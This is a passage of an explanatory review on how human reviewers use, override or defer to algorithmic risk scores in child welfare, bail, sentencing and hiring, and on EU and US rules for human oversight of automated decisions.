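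A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a rare chance to see whether officials could recognise a wrong score. Screeners on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report of abuse or neglect, which means sending somebody to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates from public records. If any child in the family scored at least 18 for the risk of removal from home, the tool labelled the report a mandatory screen-in, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

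For a time, the fault made the tool treat some items in those records as zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

A screener who ignored the score would produce a similar pattern. If she judged each report only by the call and the family's records, she would agree with correct scores more often than faulty ones without noticing a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that decisions changed markedly after the tool was introduced, so screeners as a group were not ignoring it. But some may have ignored it, and their decisions would make the others look better at spotting faults than they were.

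These faults were also easier to spot than most. The screeners could see the same records as the tool, so they could tell that a parent had a criminal record even if the tool had counted none. A forecast based on correct facts can also turn out wrong, but screeners could not learn that from the file in advance. Most of the faulty scores were close to the right ones, so the study is weaker evidence of how screeners would handle serious errors.

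The approval rule added work to closing a report but not to opening an investigation. Screeners already had reason to fear closing a report, because the child might later come to harm. However, a supervisor who approved the closure would share the blame if that happened.

### The gap between Black and white children

Cheng and colleagues used the same county's records to study race. They reported that the tool alone would have screened in 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points, while screeners using the tool had a gap of 9. The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the work:

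| Share screened in, corrected data | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The last row assumes that the county investigated every child the tool rated high-risk, which it never did. The gap between Black and white children was almost the same before and after the county adopted the tool, so screeners prevented a disparity that full automation might have caused but barely reduced the existing one. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise found that the tool did not significantly change racial disparities. In the randomised trial *Better Together?*, by contrast, the tool appeared to reduce the disparity, because teams who had it investigated far fewer low-risk Black children.

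The screeners' gap was smaller than the tool's, but that doesn't prove they had good judgement. If they had followed the tool for 40 per cent of children and screened in just over 38 per cent of the rest at random, they would have screened in about 50 per cent of Black children and 43 per cent of white children, which matches the real figures. Random decisions narrow a gap because they treat everybody alike, even if they are poor decisions in other respects.

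Comparing accuracy does not settle the matter, because the result changed with the data. The tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the screeners in the original analysis and 2 points less accurate in the corrected one. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell from these data which was better. An investigation can also change what happens to a child, which makes it hard to tell whether the original prediction was right.

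In the corrected data, 32 per cent of Black children had the mandatory label, compared with 21 per cent of white children. So although the county applied the same approval rule to everybody, screeners needed a supervisor's agreement more often to close a report about a Black child.

### When reviewers almost never override

Poland's job centres used a profiling system that sorted unemployed people into categories, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the result but, unlike the Allegheny screeners, almost never did.

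Such a low rate could mean that the system was nearly always right, but it also limits how many errors the clerks could have corrected. If a system misclassifies one person in ten and clerks change one result in a hundred, they correct at most a tenth of its errors.

Lack of time could explain much of the difference. A clerk can accept a category at once, but changing it means working out which other category fits and perhaps defending the choice. The Allegheny screeners had to consider the call and the family's history anyway, so noticing a wrong score may have taken little extra work.

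The need for approval alone is a weaker explanation, since the Allegheny screeners departed from faulty scores despite it. How supervisors respond probably matters more. A clerk may keep quiet about errors she has noticed if her supervisor treats changes as insubordination rather than as useful corrections.

A job centre's records could help separate these causes. If time is the problem, clerks should change more results on quiet days. If the approval rule is the problem, changes should be much rarer just above the score at which clerks need a signature than just below it. If clerks fear a particular supervisor, they should start changing more results when somebody else takes over, even if their caseload and the rules stay the same.

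## Interviews with decision-makers and observation of their work

Records show whether an official followed a score, but seldom why. To find out, researchers have interviewed officials and, in a few offices and courtrooms, watched them decide. The studies are small, and people don't always know or admit why they did something, so the interviews are most useful where somebody also observed the work or counted the decisions.

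### Pressure to override less

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at the Allegheny County hotline. Screeners recommend whether to investigate, and supervisors make the final decision.

Several workers felt pressure not to disagree with the tool too often. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory screen-ins. Nobody knew of an official limit, but workers believed they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. Some said they occasionally followed the tool against their own judgement. One supervisor described screeners asking whether they had to send a high-scoring report for investigation even though they saw no safety concern in it. The supervisor talked it through with them because "you don't want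 to be accused of not using the tool".

Being watched had the opposite effect on Almog's freelancers, who overrode the AI more when an employer could see them. This is probably because they expected employers to value freelancers who trusted their own judgement, while the hotline workers thought administrators wanted agreement.

Workers also had to explain each override in writing, which took extra work. The tool's designers hoped this would make people reflect. Workers found it tedious and doubted anyone used what they wrote, and some who received replies said these only explained why the score was right. Workers believed they now disagreed with the tool less than before, partly because they had given up on improving it. If so, the county was losing some of the overrides as well as information about the tool's mistakes.

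The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, reports that supervisors override the tool's default decisions "regularly". Both this report and the interviews could be right, since a supervisor might override the tool every week and still let through some reports she would rather have closed. The county could check whether overrides fall after a meeting about a high override rate. Without that comparison, the interviews are good evidence that workers felt pressure but can't show how many decisions it changed.

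Supervisors also felt pressure from the caseworkers who carry out the investigations. Caseworkers had complained to one supervisor about reports that the supervisor had sent them only because of the tool. Because caseworkers couldn't see the scores, these decisions were hard to explain to them. While Kawakami and colleagues watched, this supervisor closed a report with a score of 13 to avoid burdening the caseworkers.

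Many disagreements with the tool arose because it predicts the risk that the county will remove a child from home within two years, whereas workers wanted to know whether the child was in danger now. A supervisor gave the example of a teenager reported only for missing school, who could get a high score because of the family's history with public services. A worker who closes such a report hasn't necessarily found an error in the prediction, so the override rate is a poor measure of how often the tool is wrong.

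### Scores as a justification

Judges deciding on release before trial have to worry about newspapers and voters, as well as the administrators and colleagues who worried the hotline workers. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West of the United States. They made up 44 per cent of the judges assigned to pretrial release hearings there. Esthappan also observed hearings in the Midwestern court for 50 hours, but does not report how many. Court staff said hearings lasted from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most often about five minutes.

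Judges used the scores in several ways, and some relied on the score instead of reading the file when they were short of time. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said that if he had just run into court without preparing, he would open the file and go straight to the number. He was also one of the judges who wanted to know why a score was high before accepting it, so his scrutiny depended on how busy he was.

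Judges set the score aside when they thought it missed something important. Judge Garcia said she dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, because the score reflected an old criminal record. She also said the scores overlooked dangerous weapons. Months later, Esthappan watched her deal with six cases in half an hour, using a standard script. In the seventh, the defendant had a high-capacity gun magazine and a low score. While his lawyer was still citing the score, Judge Garcia interrupted and ordered detention, saying the charge outweighed it. Her behaviour matched what she had said in the interview, but this does not show whether detention was the right decision.

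A score could also help a judge defend an unpopular decision. Judge Hall said that he sometimes used one "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". If a victim wanted the defendant locked up, he might tell the court that a risk assessment guided its decisions and that the defendant had scored well. This is the protection from blame that Albright inferred from Kentucky's bail records.

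In most of the hearings Esthappan observed, the judge began by saying that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was politically awkward, judges would say "despite" the score and give a brief moral assessment of the case. They feared releasing someone who then hurt somebody, and judges in the Southern court said they didn't want to end up in tomorrow's newspaper. Judges faced no similar consequences for detaining a harmless person.

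Esthappan concludes that judges used scores selectively to justify harsh decisions. The fear of publicity makes that plausible, but the examples are mixed. Judge Hall used a low score to defend leniency, and Judge Garcia ignored scores in both directions. Esthappan acknowledges that the study doesn't systematically measure how these practices affected who got out of jail. The study gives good evidence that judges cite scores when it suits them, but weaker evidence that the scores made decisions harsher overall.

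Scores in the middle of the range seem to have had little influence in either setting. One of Esthappan's judges found scores most useful when they were very high or very low, and the hotline workers generally disregarded scores between about 10 and 14. McLaughlin and Spiess recommend withholding advice in uncertain cases, and these reviewers were in effect already deciding such cases without it. An agency that wants reviewers to use middling scores would probably have to explain what they are based on, as the hotline workers asked.

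### Tools that judges ignored

For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties about a sentencing tool the state had introduced in July 2020. Almost none of them used it. Two said they consulted it regularly, but neither could remember a case in which it had changed what they did.

The tool calculates a defendant's risk of reconviction on a scale from 0 to 18, but judges never see the number. Pennsylvania's Sentencing Commission, which built the tool, removed the most controversial features after receiving more than 100 mostly hostile public submissions. In the final version, judges see "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion that the judge order a report on the defendant's background, which might help the judge find an alternative to the usual sentence.

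Judges had already decided how often to order these reports, and nearly half of those interviewed didn't find them helpful. A report could take 60 days or longer, and one judge refused to keep somebody in jail for another eight weeks on a computer program's suggestion. Others didn't know the tool existed or where to find its output. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check whether the county used it. The pandemic had disrupted the Commission's training. Some judges may not have given training their full attention in any case, since another judge was attending an online course while talking to Pruss.

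The tool also gave judges very little protection from blame. The same words appear for low-risk and high-risk defendants, so a judge could hardly cite them to defend a lenient sentence.

Pruss argues that "algorithm aversion" is the wrong explanation for this, and her evidence supports her. Most of the judges wanted more data when sentencing, and some were enthusiastic about other risk assessments. Some resented limits on their discretion, including one who said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot", but judges usually mentioned distrust of the tool only after Pruss asked about further concerns.

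Angèle Christin's ethnography of another American court found a different reason for the same behaviour. As Esthappan describes her work, judges saw risk scores as a way to oversee their discretion and as a threat to their professional skill, so they effectively ignored the scores. Sociologists use the term decoupling when an organisation officially adopts a practice but its staff carry on much as before. Pruss adds that the legal professionals Christin studied feared the tool would expose their performance to surveillance, and responded by dragging their feet. Pruss saw no such surveillance in Pennsylvania.

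A court needs to know whether its judges can't find the score or fear surveillance. Judges who can't find it need a better form and better training, but those who fear surveillance might resist more if the court made the score prominent and began counting overrides.

The Commission's own analysis supports what the Pennsylvania judges told Pruss, because the rate at which judges ordered reports did not change as it would have if they had followed the tool. This support matters because only 17 per cent of the judges she approached agreed to take part, and those who did were probably more interested in risk assessment than most. But the Commission's figures can't confirm the reasons the judges gave, because the rate would have been the same whether judges disliked the tool or had never noticed it.

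### Recruiters who felt in control

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports on interviews with 22 American recruiting professionals, conducted between September and December 2025, about how they used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, in hiring. Unlike the Pennsylvania judges, these recruiters used the technology constantly, and many felt they had little choice.

Some of the pressure on recruiters to use AI came from their superiors. One recruiter's company had set a corporate goal for the following year of using AI to be more productive, and another recruiter said the company was asking them to use it. Applicants added to the pressure by using AI to apply for many more jobs, including ones they were plainly unsuited to, and to tailor their résumés to each advertisement. Recruiters also saw colleagues filling posts faster with AI's help.

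Nearly all the recruiters still felt in charge. "I'm the deciding factor, right?" one said. They usually made the final choice themselves and regarded the AI's earlier work as clerical. But the AI often wrote the job description, the interview questions and the scoring criteria, then summarised what each candidate had said. Surati and colleagues call it an "invisible architect" because it shaped the choice before the recruiter made it.

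The warehouse manager could lose influence in the same way. She asks the software to draft an advertisement, and it lists experience with a particular stock-control system as a requirement. It then writes a question about that system, gives the answer a fifth of the marks and mentions the system in its summary of every interview. She rejects an excellent supervisor whose last employer used a different system. She made the decision and the software never recommended "reject", so the firm would find nothing unusual in its log of recommendations and overrides.

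One recruiter's team used AI-written scoring criteria without noticing that the seventh item didn't belong. It distorted how they ranked candidates, and they then wondered whether they should have asked candidates about it.

Another recruiter used an AI agent to screen applicants and said she could "almost blindly" send the 15 per cent it approved to interview. She felt in control because she gave the agent its instructions and was "still the responsible one". But this responsibility didn't give her the information she needed to correct the agent's decisions. She would meet any unsuitable applicants it approved, but would have no reason to look at suitable applicants it rejected.

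Several recruiters said that they or their hiring managers seldom checked the AI's work against the original material. One said people very rarely went back to an interview transcript. Aka and colleagues reported that micro1, a hiring platform, had observed the same of its recruiters.

The interviews show how the influence of AI tools on hiring could go unnoticed. But Surati and colleagues didn't compare hiring with and without AI, so they couldn't measure how much these tools changed who got a job. A recruiter who accepts AI-written criteria might have written similar ones herself.

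Recruiters' estimates of the time AI saved varied more than the paper's conclusion of "marginal efficiency gains" suggests. One recruiter said AI saved 60 per cent of the day, while another said it helped a little but hadn't increased anybody's placements much. These accounts may be compatible. If AI cuts the time for each application from six minutes to three, but applications double from 100 to 200, the recruiter still spends ten hours on them. Recruiters also had new work, such as checking whether an applicant was real.

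Some recruiters thought they were losing skills. A junior recruiter worried about being unable to do her job without ChatGPT, and another said that when she used AI-written screening questions she was just reading from a prompter. Some also gained skills, including one who had learned to write spreadsheet formulas. Nobody tested the recruiters' skills, and Surati and colleagues worded the questions about deskilling to make it seem normal. That may have made it easier for recruiters to be honest, but it may also have encouraged them to agree that they were losing skills.

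Agency recruiters described a more direct effect of incentives. They said that, to meet their targets, some colleagues used AI to improve candidates' résumés before sending them to employers, who were then disappointed when they interviewed the candidates. The loan officers Berg and colleagues studied similarly altered applications to get loans approved. In both cases, the person with the target left someone else to bear the consequences of a poor choice.

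Surati and colleagues sought out people who already used generative AI in hiring, so their study can't show how many recruiters have refused to use it or what happened to those who did.

### Credit for a good hire

One of these recruiters wondered when she would stop being relevant. She was trying to ask candidates more about the human side of their experience, which she thought AI couldn't assess. Others stressed their feel for a company's culture. These skills may be useful, but they are also the parts of the job that best show why an employer still needs a recruiter.

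The psychologist Paul Meehl suggested in 1986 that this kind of worry makes professionals resist standard procedures. *Threat of Technological Unemployment* (Nolan, Carter and Dalal, 2016) tested his idea in two studies of hiring. In the first, practitioners received less credit for how a hire turned out if they had used a structured interview instead of an unstructured one, or had combined the evidence analytically instead of forming an overall impression.

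The second study found that practitioners expected this. Those who thought others would see them as having less control over the hire were more worried about their value to their employer and less willing to use the procedure. According to NeoAcademic's *Hiring Managers Fear Being Replaced by IO Technology* (2016), the choice of procedure explained 22 per cent of the variation in how much control managers expected others to think they had.

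Both studies concern standard procedures rather than modern AI, and the second measured people's intentions rather than their behaviour. The social pressure may also have changed. A manager in 2016 might have looked replaceable if she relied on a formula, but some of the recruiters interviewed in 2025 risked looking out of date if they avoided AI. They could satisfy their bosses by using it for everything up to the final choice, and protect their standing by insisting that they made that choice themselves. That would give them a reason to play down the AI's influence when asked about it.

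Losing credit might also have an advantage, because a standard procedure that makes a manager look less responsible for a good hire may also make her look less responsible for a bad one. Suppose the warehouse manager's standing rises by 2 points after a good hire and falls by 4 after a bad one, and that attributing the choice to the software halves both effects. If she is 90 per cent sure of a candidate, she can expect to gain 1.4 points if the choice looks like hers and 0.7 if it looks like the software's. If she is only 60 per cent sure, she can expect to lose 0.4 points if it looks like hers and 0.2 if it looks like the software's. She therefore does best to claim the safe choices as her own and attribute the doubtful ones to the software. Judge Hall did something similar when he cited the score because he expected a victim to object.

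### Stated reasons and observed behaviour

A screener at the Allegheny hotline told Kawakami and colleagues that the tool had never changed any of their recommendations. The researchers then watched the same person decide to close a report, see a high score and recommend an investigation instead. "I have to recommend it," the screener said, although the score was below the level at which an investigation became mandatory. Interviews alone would not have revealed this change. The screener may have forgotten earlier cases, or may have thought of this as following a rule rather than changing their mind. Kawakami and colleagues saw screeners make only seven recommendations with the tool, too few to estimate how often this happens.

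Workers could also be wrong about the tool's effects. One thought the county would need at least 50 per cent more caseworkers if it always followed the tool. In the corrected data that Stapleton and colleagues analysed, following the tool alone would have raised the share of children screened in by about 35 per cent for Black children and 16 per cent for white children. If the need for caseworkers rises in proportion to investigations, the worker's estimate was too high.

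The reasons workers gave for departing from the score are harder to check. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes one worker who thought that a prison term ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today". Ignoring old convictions could well have helped make the gap between Black and white children smaller in the workers' decisions than in the tool's, but random departures from the tool could have too.

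Judges can truthfully say that they usually follow an algorithm's recommendations even if they often reject one kind of recommendation. In a national survey by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites, 79 per cent of judges said that their decisions were always or often consistent with the risk assessment's recommendations. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' election study could truthfully have given the same answer, because about 77 per cent of their decisions matched the algorithm's. But most of those matches were releases, and when the algorithm recommended detention, the judges released the defendant two times out of three. Survey responses would be more informative if judges were asked about release and detention recommendations separately.

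Esthappan suggests studying courtroom transcripts next. These could show whether judges mention a score more often when it supports their decision, and whether they do so more when a victim objects or an election is near, but not whether the judge would have decided differently without the score. To learn that, a court would have to withhold the score at random in some cases, as Dane County did, and compare the decisions as well as the explanations.

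## Law, liability and public blame

Judges and hotline workers told interviewers that they worried about newspapers, voters and their own administrators. European and American rules add legal consequences, but mostly for the organisation that uses an algorithm or the company that supplies it. These consequences affect the reviewer indirectly, through what her employer asks her to do and the records it keeps as proof that she did it.

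### Oversight duties in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes software that helps choose job applicants, students, borrowers or benefit claimants as high-risk. The Act divides the duty of human oversight between the software's supplier and the organisation that uses it.

*Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes in its amended form, requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output too much, which the article calls automation bias. Instructions don't prevent this bias, though a supplier might try to meet the requirement with an on-screen warning. A warning also doesn't help a manager who knowingly follows a bad recommendation to avoid blame.

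*Article 26* requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention reviewers' pay, targets or promotion, and it leaves employers free to organise their own resources. The warehouse firm could send its manager on a course, give her written authority to override the software and still pay her a bonus for each file she closes. A court might decide that "support" includes enough time to read the files, but the article doesn't define the word.

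Employers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. The warehouse firm's score predicts how an applicant will be doing after a year, so a firm that kept the logs for only six months would delete the recommendation before it knew how the hire had turned out. The logs also might not include the manager's final decision or her reasons.

National authorities will be able to fine an employer that breaches Article 26 up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The employer, not the reviewer, pays this fine, and so has a reason to collect evidence of oversight. Signatures and training certificates are much easier to collect than evidence of good judgement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that nobody has a clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias. A regulator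 could count how many faulty recommendations reviewers catch, but only where somebody knows which ones were faulty.

None of these duties applies to hiring, admissions or credit yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, set 2 December 2027 as the starting date for AI used for these purposes. The previous date was 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review. The duties will apply to high-risk AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

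Systems in use before the starting date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore install screening software in November 2027 and avoid the oversight duties as long as its design did not change significantly. That gives employers a reason to keep old software, even if a newer version is more accurate.

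Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on what the system is for. Human involvement matters only when a supplier claims an exemption on the grounds that the software does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already finished. Suppliers can't use this exemption for software that profiles people. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that recommends jobseekers to employers remains high-risk because its recommendations directly affect who gets referred.

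### When a score counts as the decision

A signature may carry more legal weight under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The examples in the law's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

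An organisation may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it has to let the person ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives firms an incentive to add a reviewer. If the warehouse firm's manager clicks "confirm" on each rejection the software makes, the firm can claim that a human decided. European data protection authorities warned in guidelines adopted in 2018 that a token gesture is not enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. But an applicant who sees only the rejection letter cannot tell whether the manager considered the application before confirming the rejection.

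SCHUFA, a German credit agency, also argued that somebody else made the decision, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and a broad outline of its method. Citing trade secrecy, it did not reveal what went into the score or how it weighted each item, and it said that its customers made the decisions.

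The German court handling OQ's case thought the law would have a gap if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. People are entitled to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but SCHUFA wouldn't have to provide that information, and the lender couldn't provide it because it didn't have it.

The CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, quotes the Court's observation that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". The Court also worried that companies could get around Article 22 if a score counted only as preparation for somebody else's decision, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.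 The law firm Bristows says in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the Court treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, which protects people even if they never invoke it.

An agency is therefore still covered by Article 22 if the reviewer always follows its score. The test is sensible because it depends on what the lender's staff do with a score, not on their job titles. But the Court didn't specify how often a lender must follow scores before it "draws strongly" on them. Lenders and agencies now have a reason to show that staff sometimes depart from the score, and the simplest evidence is a count of overrides.

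A count of overrides would be poor evidence of judgement. Suppose a bank refuses all 1,000 applicants with low scores, although 200 of them would have repaid. To look more independent, it tells its staff to approve 100 of the 1,000, which makes the override rate 10 per cent however staff choose. About 20 of the 100 would repay if staff chose at random, but perhaps 60 would if staff phoned employers and studied bank statements.

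### American courts and California's rules

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to make judges more careful with risk scores by warning them. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges after a drive-by shooting in which prosecutors said he drove the car. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment, and the judge referred to them when ruling out probation. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company kept its method for calculating them secret.

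The court let judges keep using the scores but required a written warning in every report that contains them. The warning includes statements that the company doesn't disclose how it calculates the scores, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. Because every report carries much the same warning, it can lower a judge's trust in all the scores without helping her identify the faulty ones.

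The court also said that a score must not determine whether somebody goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must support the sentence with reasons independent of the score. This makes it harder for judges to deflect blame, since they can't tell an angry victim that the score determined the sentence. But it also encourages judges who have relied on the score to find other reasons afterwards. Loomis's sentence stood partly because the trial judge said it would have been the same without COMPAS, a claim nobody could check.

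*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the supplier's liability. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Like SCHUFA, Workday argued that its customers made the decisions.

In July 2024 a federal court in California let Mobley's main discrimination claims continue. It accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if the employers had handed their traditional job of rejecting applicants to its software. In May 2025 the court let the age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

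Liability gives a supplier a strong reason to test its software for bias, because applicants to many employers could sue it at once. It also gives the supplier a reason to have someone at the employer take the final step, since a company that only informs a human decision looks less like the employer's agent. The supplier could require this in its contracts and have its software show a rating instead of "reject". The employer would remain liable for discrimination either way, so a reviewer who signs off on the software's results without checking them would protect the supplier more than her own firm.

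California's privacy regulator has tried to define what a human reviewer has to do. Its rules on automated decisions cover hiring, lending, housing, education and health care, and businesses already using such software must comply by January 2027. They have to notify people, explain how the software reached its result and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules apply when software entirely or substantially replaces a human decision. Software falls outside them only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

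This definition makes nominal review harder to defend, but real review takes time. If the warehouse firm gets 2,000 applications a month and the manager spends three minutes on each, she needs 100 hours. In one eight-hour day, she would have about 14 seconds for each application, too little to analyse anything. The firm can pay for the hours, or give applicants the notices and choices that the rules require. It might also claim that the 14-second review qualifies and rely on not being investigated.

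The definition also doesn't cover what happens to reviewers after they disagree with the algorithm. The Allegheny hotline workers would probably have met the definition, since they understood what a high score meant, considered other evidence and could depart from the score. Several of them still felt pressure not to depart from it too often.

California's September 2026 law against firing people by AI alone gives employers a similar reason to have a manager approve each dismissal. The manager has more reason of her own to check a dismissal closely than a rejection, because a wrongful dismissal is easier to notice. A rejected applicant seldom learns enough to complain, whereas a dismissed employee knows the job and the manager, and may have years of good appraisals to show a court. A busy manager could still approve a wrongful dismissal without checking.

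### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, officials reviewed childcare benefit applications without being able to find out why an algorithm had flagged them. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which also pays these benefits, used a model to score applications for the risk of mistakes and fraud, and an official reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials received no information about what had produced a high score. Not having Dutch nationality was one factor that raised the score.

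An official who found nothing wrong with a file therefore couldn't tell whether the model was wrong or she had missed something. She also had reason to be harsh, because politicians were demanding action against benefit fraud and a family she cleared might later turn out to have cheated. According to Amnesty, there was a financial incentive as well, because the authority had to show that its anti-fraud work recovered enough money to justify the cost.

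The wider affair harmed tens of thousands of parents. The authority demanded back whole years of benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, over errors as small as a missing signature. For years the country's highest administrative court upheld this strict reading of the law, so parents who appealed usually got no relief.

A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and the courts shared responsibility. The government resigned the following month. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. Public prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation of the tax authority. These consequences came years after most of the decisions and fell mainly on institutions and politicians, so they could hardly have influenced an official deciding in 2014 whether to clear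 a family.

The model was only one cause of the affair. Many families came under suspicion because investigators were targeting their childcare agency, and the repayment rules would have ruined people no matter how the authority had selected them. Explaining the scores might have helped officials clear more of the flagged families, but it would not have reduced the penalty for the rest.

### Whom the public blames

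The Dutch public had several institutions to blame. Experiments can measure more precisely how people divide blame among a machine, its developers and the person using it.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with a total of 1,153 participants, who read about harmful decisions by AI systems and judged how much blame each party deserved. Participants blamed both the developers and the users heavily. Whether they also blamed the machine depended mostly on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. Those who thought so blamed the machine as much as the humans.

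Simple explanations from the AI didn't change how much people blamed anyone. When the explanation was plainly discriminatory, for example because it cited race or gender, people blamed the developers and users more but didn't blame the machine more. Blame for developers depended most on unfairness, and blame for users on the seriousness of the harm. A reviewer who approves a harmful decision therefore can't assume that people will blame the machine instead. But the studies didn't compare users who followed an AI with users who overrode it, so they can't show whether following it reduces the blame on the user.

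Lima and colleagues also cite research in which people blamed highly autonomous machines more than supervised ones. If so, a firm that adds a reviewer may reduce the blame on its software, and the reviewer may receive some of the remaining blame even if she had 14 seconds to look at the file.

In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers* (2024), Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested how following or overriding advice affects the blame a decision-maker receives. In two survey experiments with representative American samples, participants evaluated a judge who had either agreed or disagreed with an algorithm. The researchers expected agreement to reduce blame and disagreement to increase it, but found no support for either effect. Blame also did not differ significantly between advice from an algorithm and advice from other sources. Some participants blamed the judge more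 for agreeing, because they thought the judge was abdicating responsibility.

An experiment on medical liability found some protection for doctors who accepted an AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in cases where a patient had come to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection.

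In that experiment, following advice protected doctors when the advice also matched accepted practice. Medicine often has a standard treatment that jurors can compare the decision with. Hiring managers have no standard decision for a particular applicant, so the finding may not apply to them. It may apply better to bail in states such as Kentucky, where the legislature has said what judges should normally do.

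### The protection reviewers expect

Reviewers often act as if following an algorithm gives them a good deal of protection from blame. Kentucky's judges became more lenient when the state recommended leniency, and Judge Hall cited scores to defend decisions that victims disliked. The public's answers in the judge experiments suggest that following an algorithm gives much less protection, at least on average.

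If the fear is exaggerated, it leads to bad decisions that don't even benefit the reviewer. Suppose the warehouse manager believes that making a bad hire against a "reject" would be nine times as bad for her as missing a good applicant, when it would really be four times as bad. She insists on being 90 per cent sure that an applicant is suitable, when 80 per cent would be enough. She refuses an applicant with an 85 per cent chance of being suitable because she puts her expected loss at 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 if she hires him and 0.85 if she refuses him. Her true expected loss from hiring him is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6. Hiring him would have been better for both her and the firm.

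But the surveys may understate the risk to reviewers who override an algorithm. They measure how people react after hearing about a case, whereas most judges' decisions never reach the public. An override may make a case more likely to appear in a newspaper or an opponent's campaign, because "the judge ignored the warning" is an easy story to tell. An average can also hide a small group of very angry people, and a few of them may be enough to threaten a judge's career. An ordinary manager answers to her boss rather than the public, and her boss may have bought the software and want to see people use it.

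Researchers could compare expected and actual blame by describing the same bad decision, made either with or against a recommendation, to reviewers and their superiors. The reviewers would predict how much blame they would get, and the superiors would say how much they would give. Nolan and colleagues made a similar comparison for hiring procedures and found that practitioners correctly expected to get less credit when they used standardised methods. If reviewers overestimated the blame for overriding a recommendation, their employer could show them the results. If their predictions were accurate, the employer would have to change how superiors treat a reasonable override that goes wrong.

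## Tests of different review procedures

An employer can also change the review itself, for example by deciding when the manager sees the recommendation or what she has to write down. Researchers have tested some of these changes, though mostly on tasks other than selection and with participants who had little to lose.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

If a warehouse manager sees the algorithm's "reject" recommendation before she opens a file, she may read the file looking for reasons to agree. Making her record her own view before she sees the recommendation should prevent that, and it also stops her from skipping the file.

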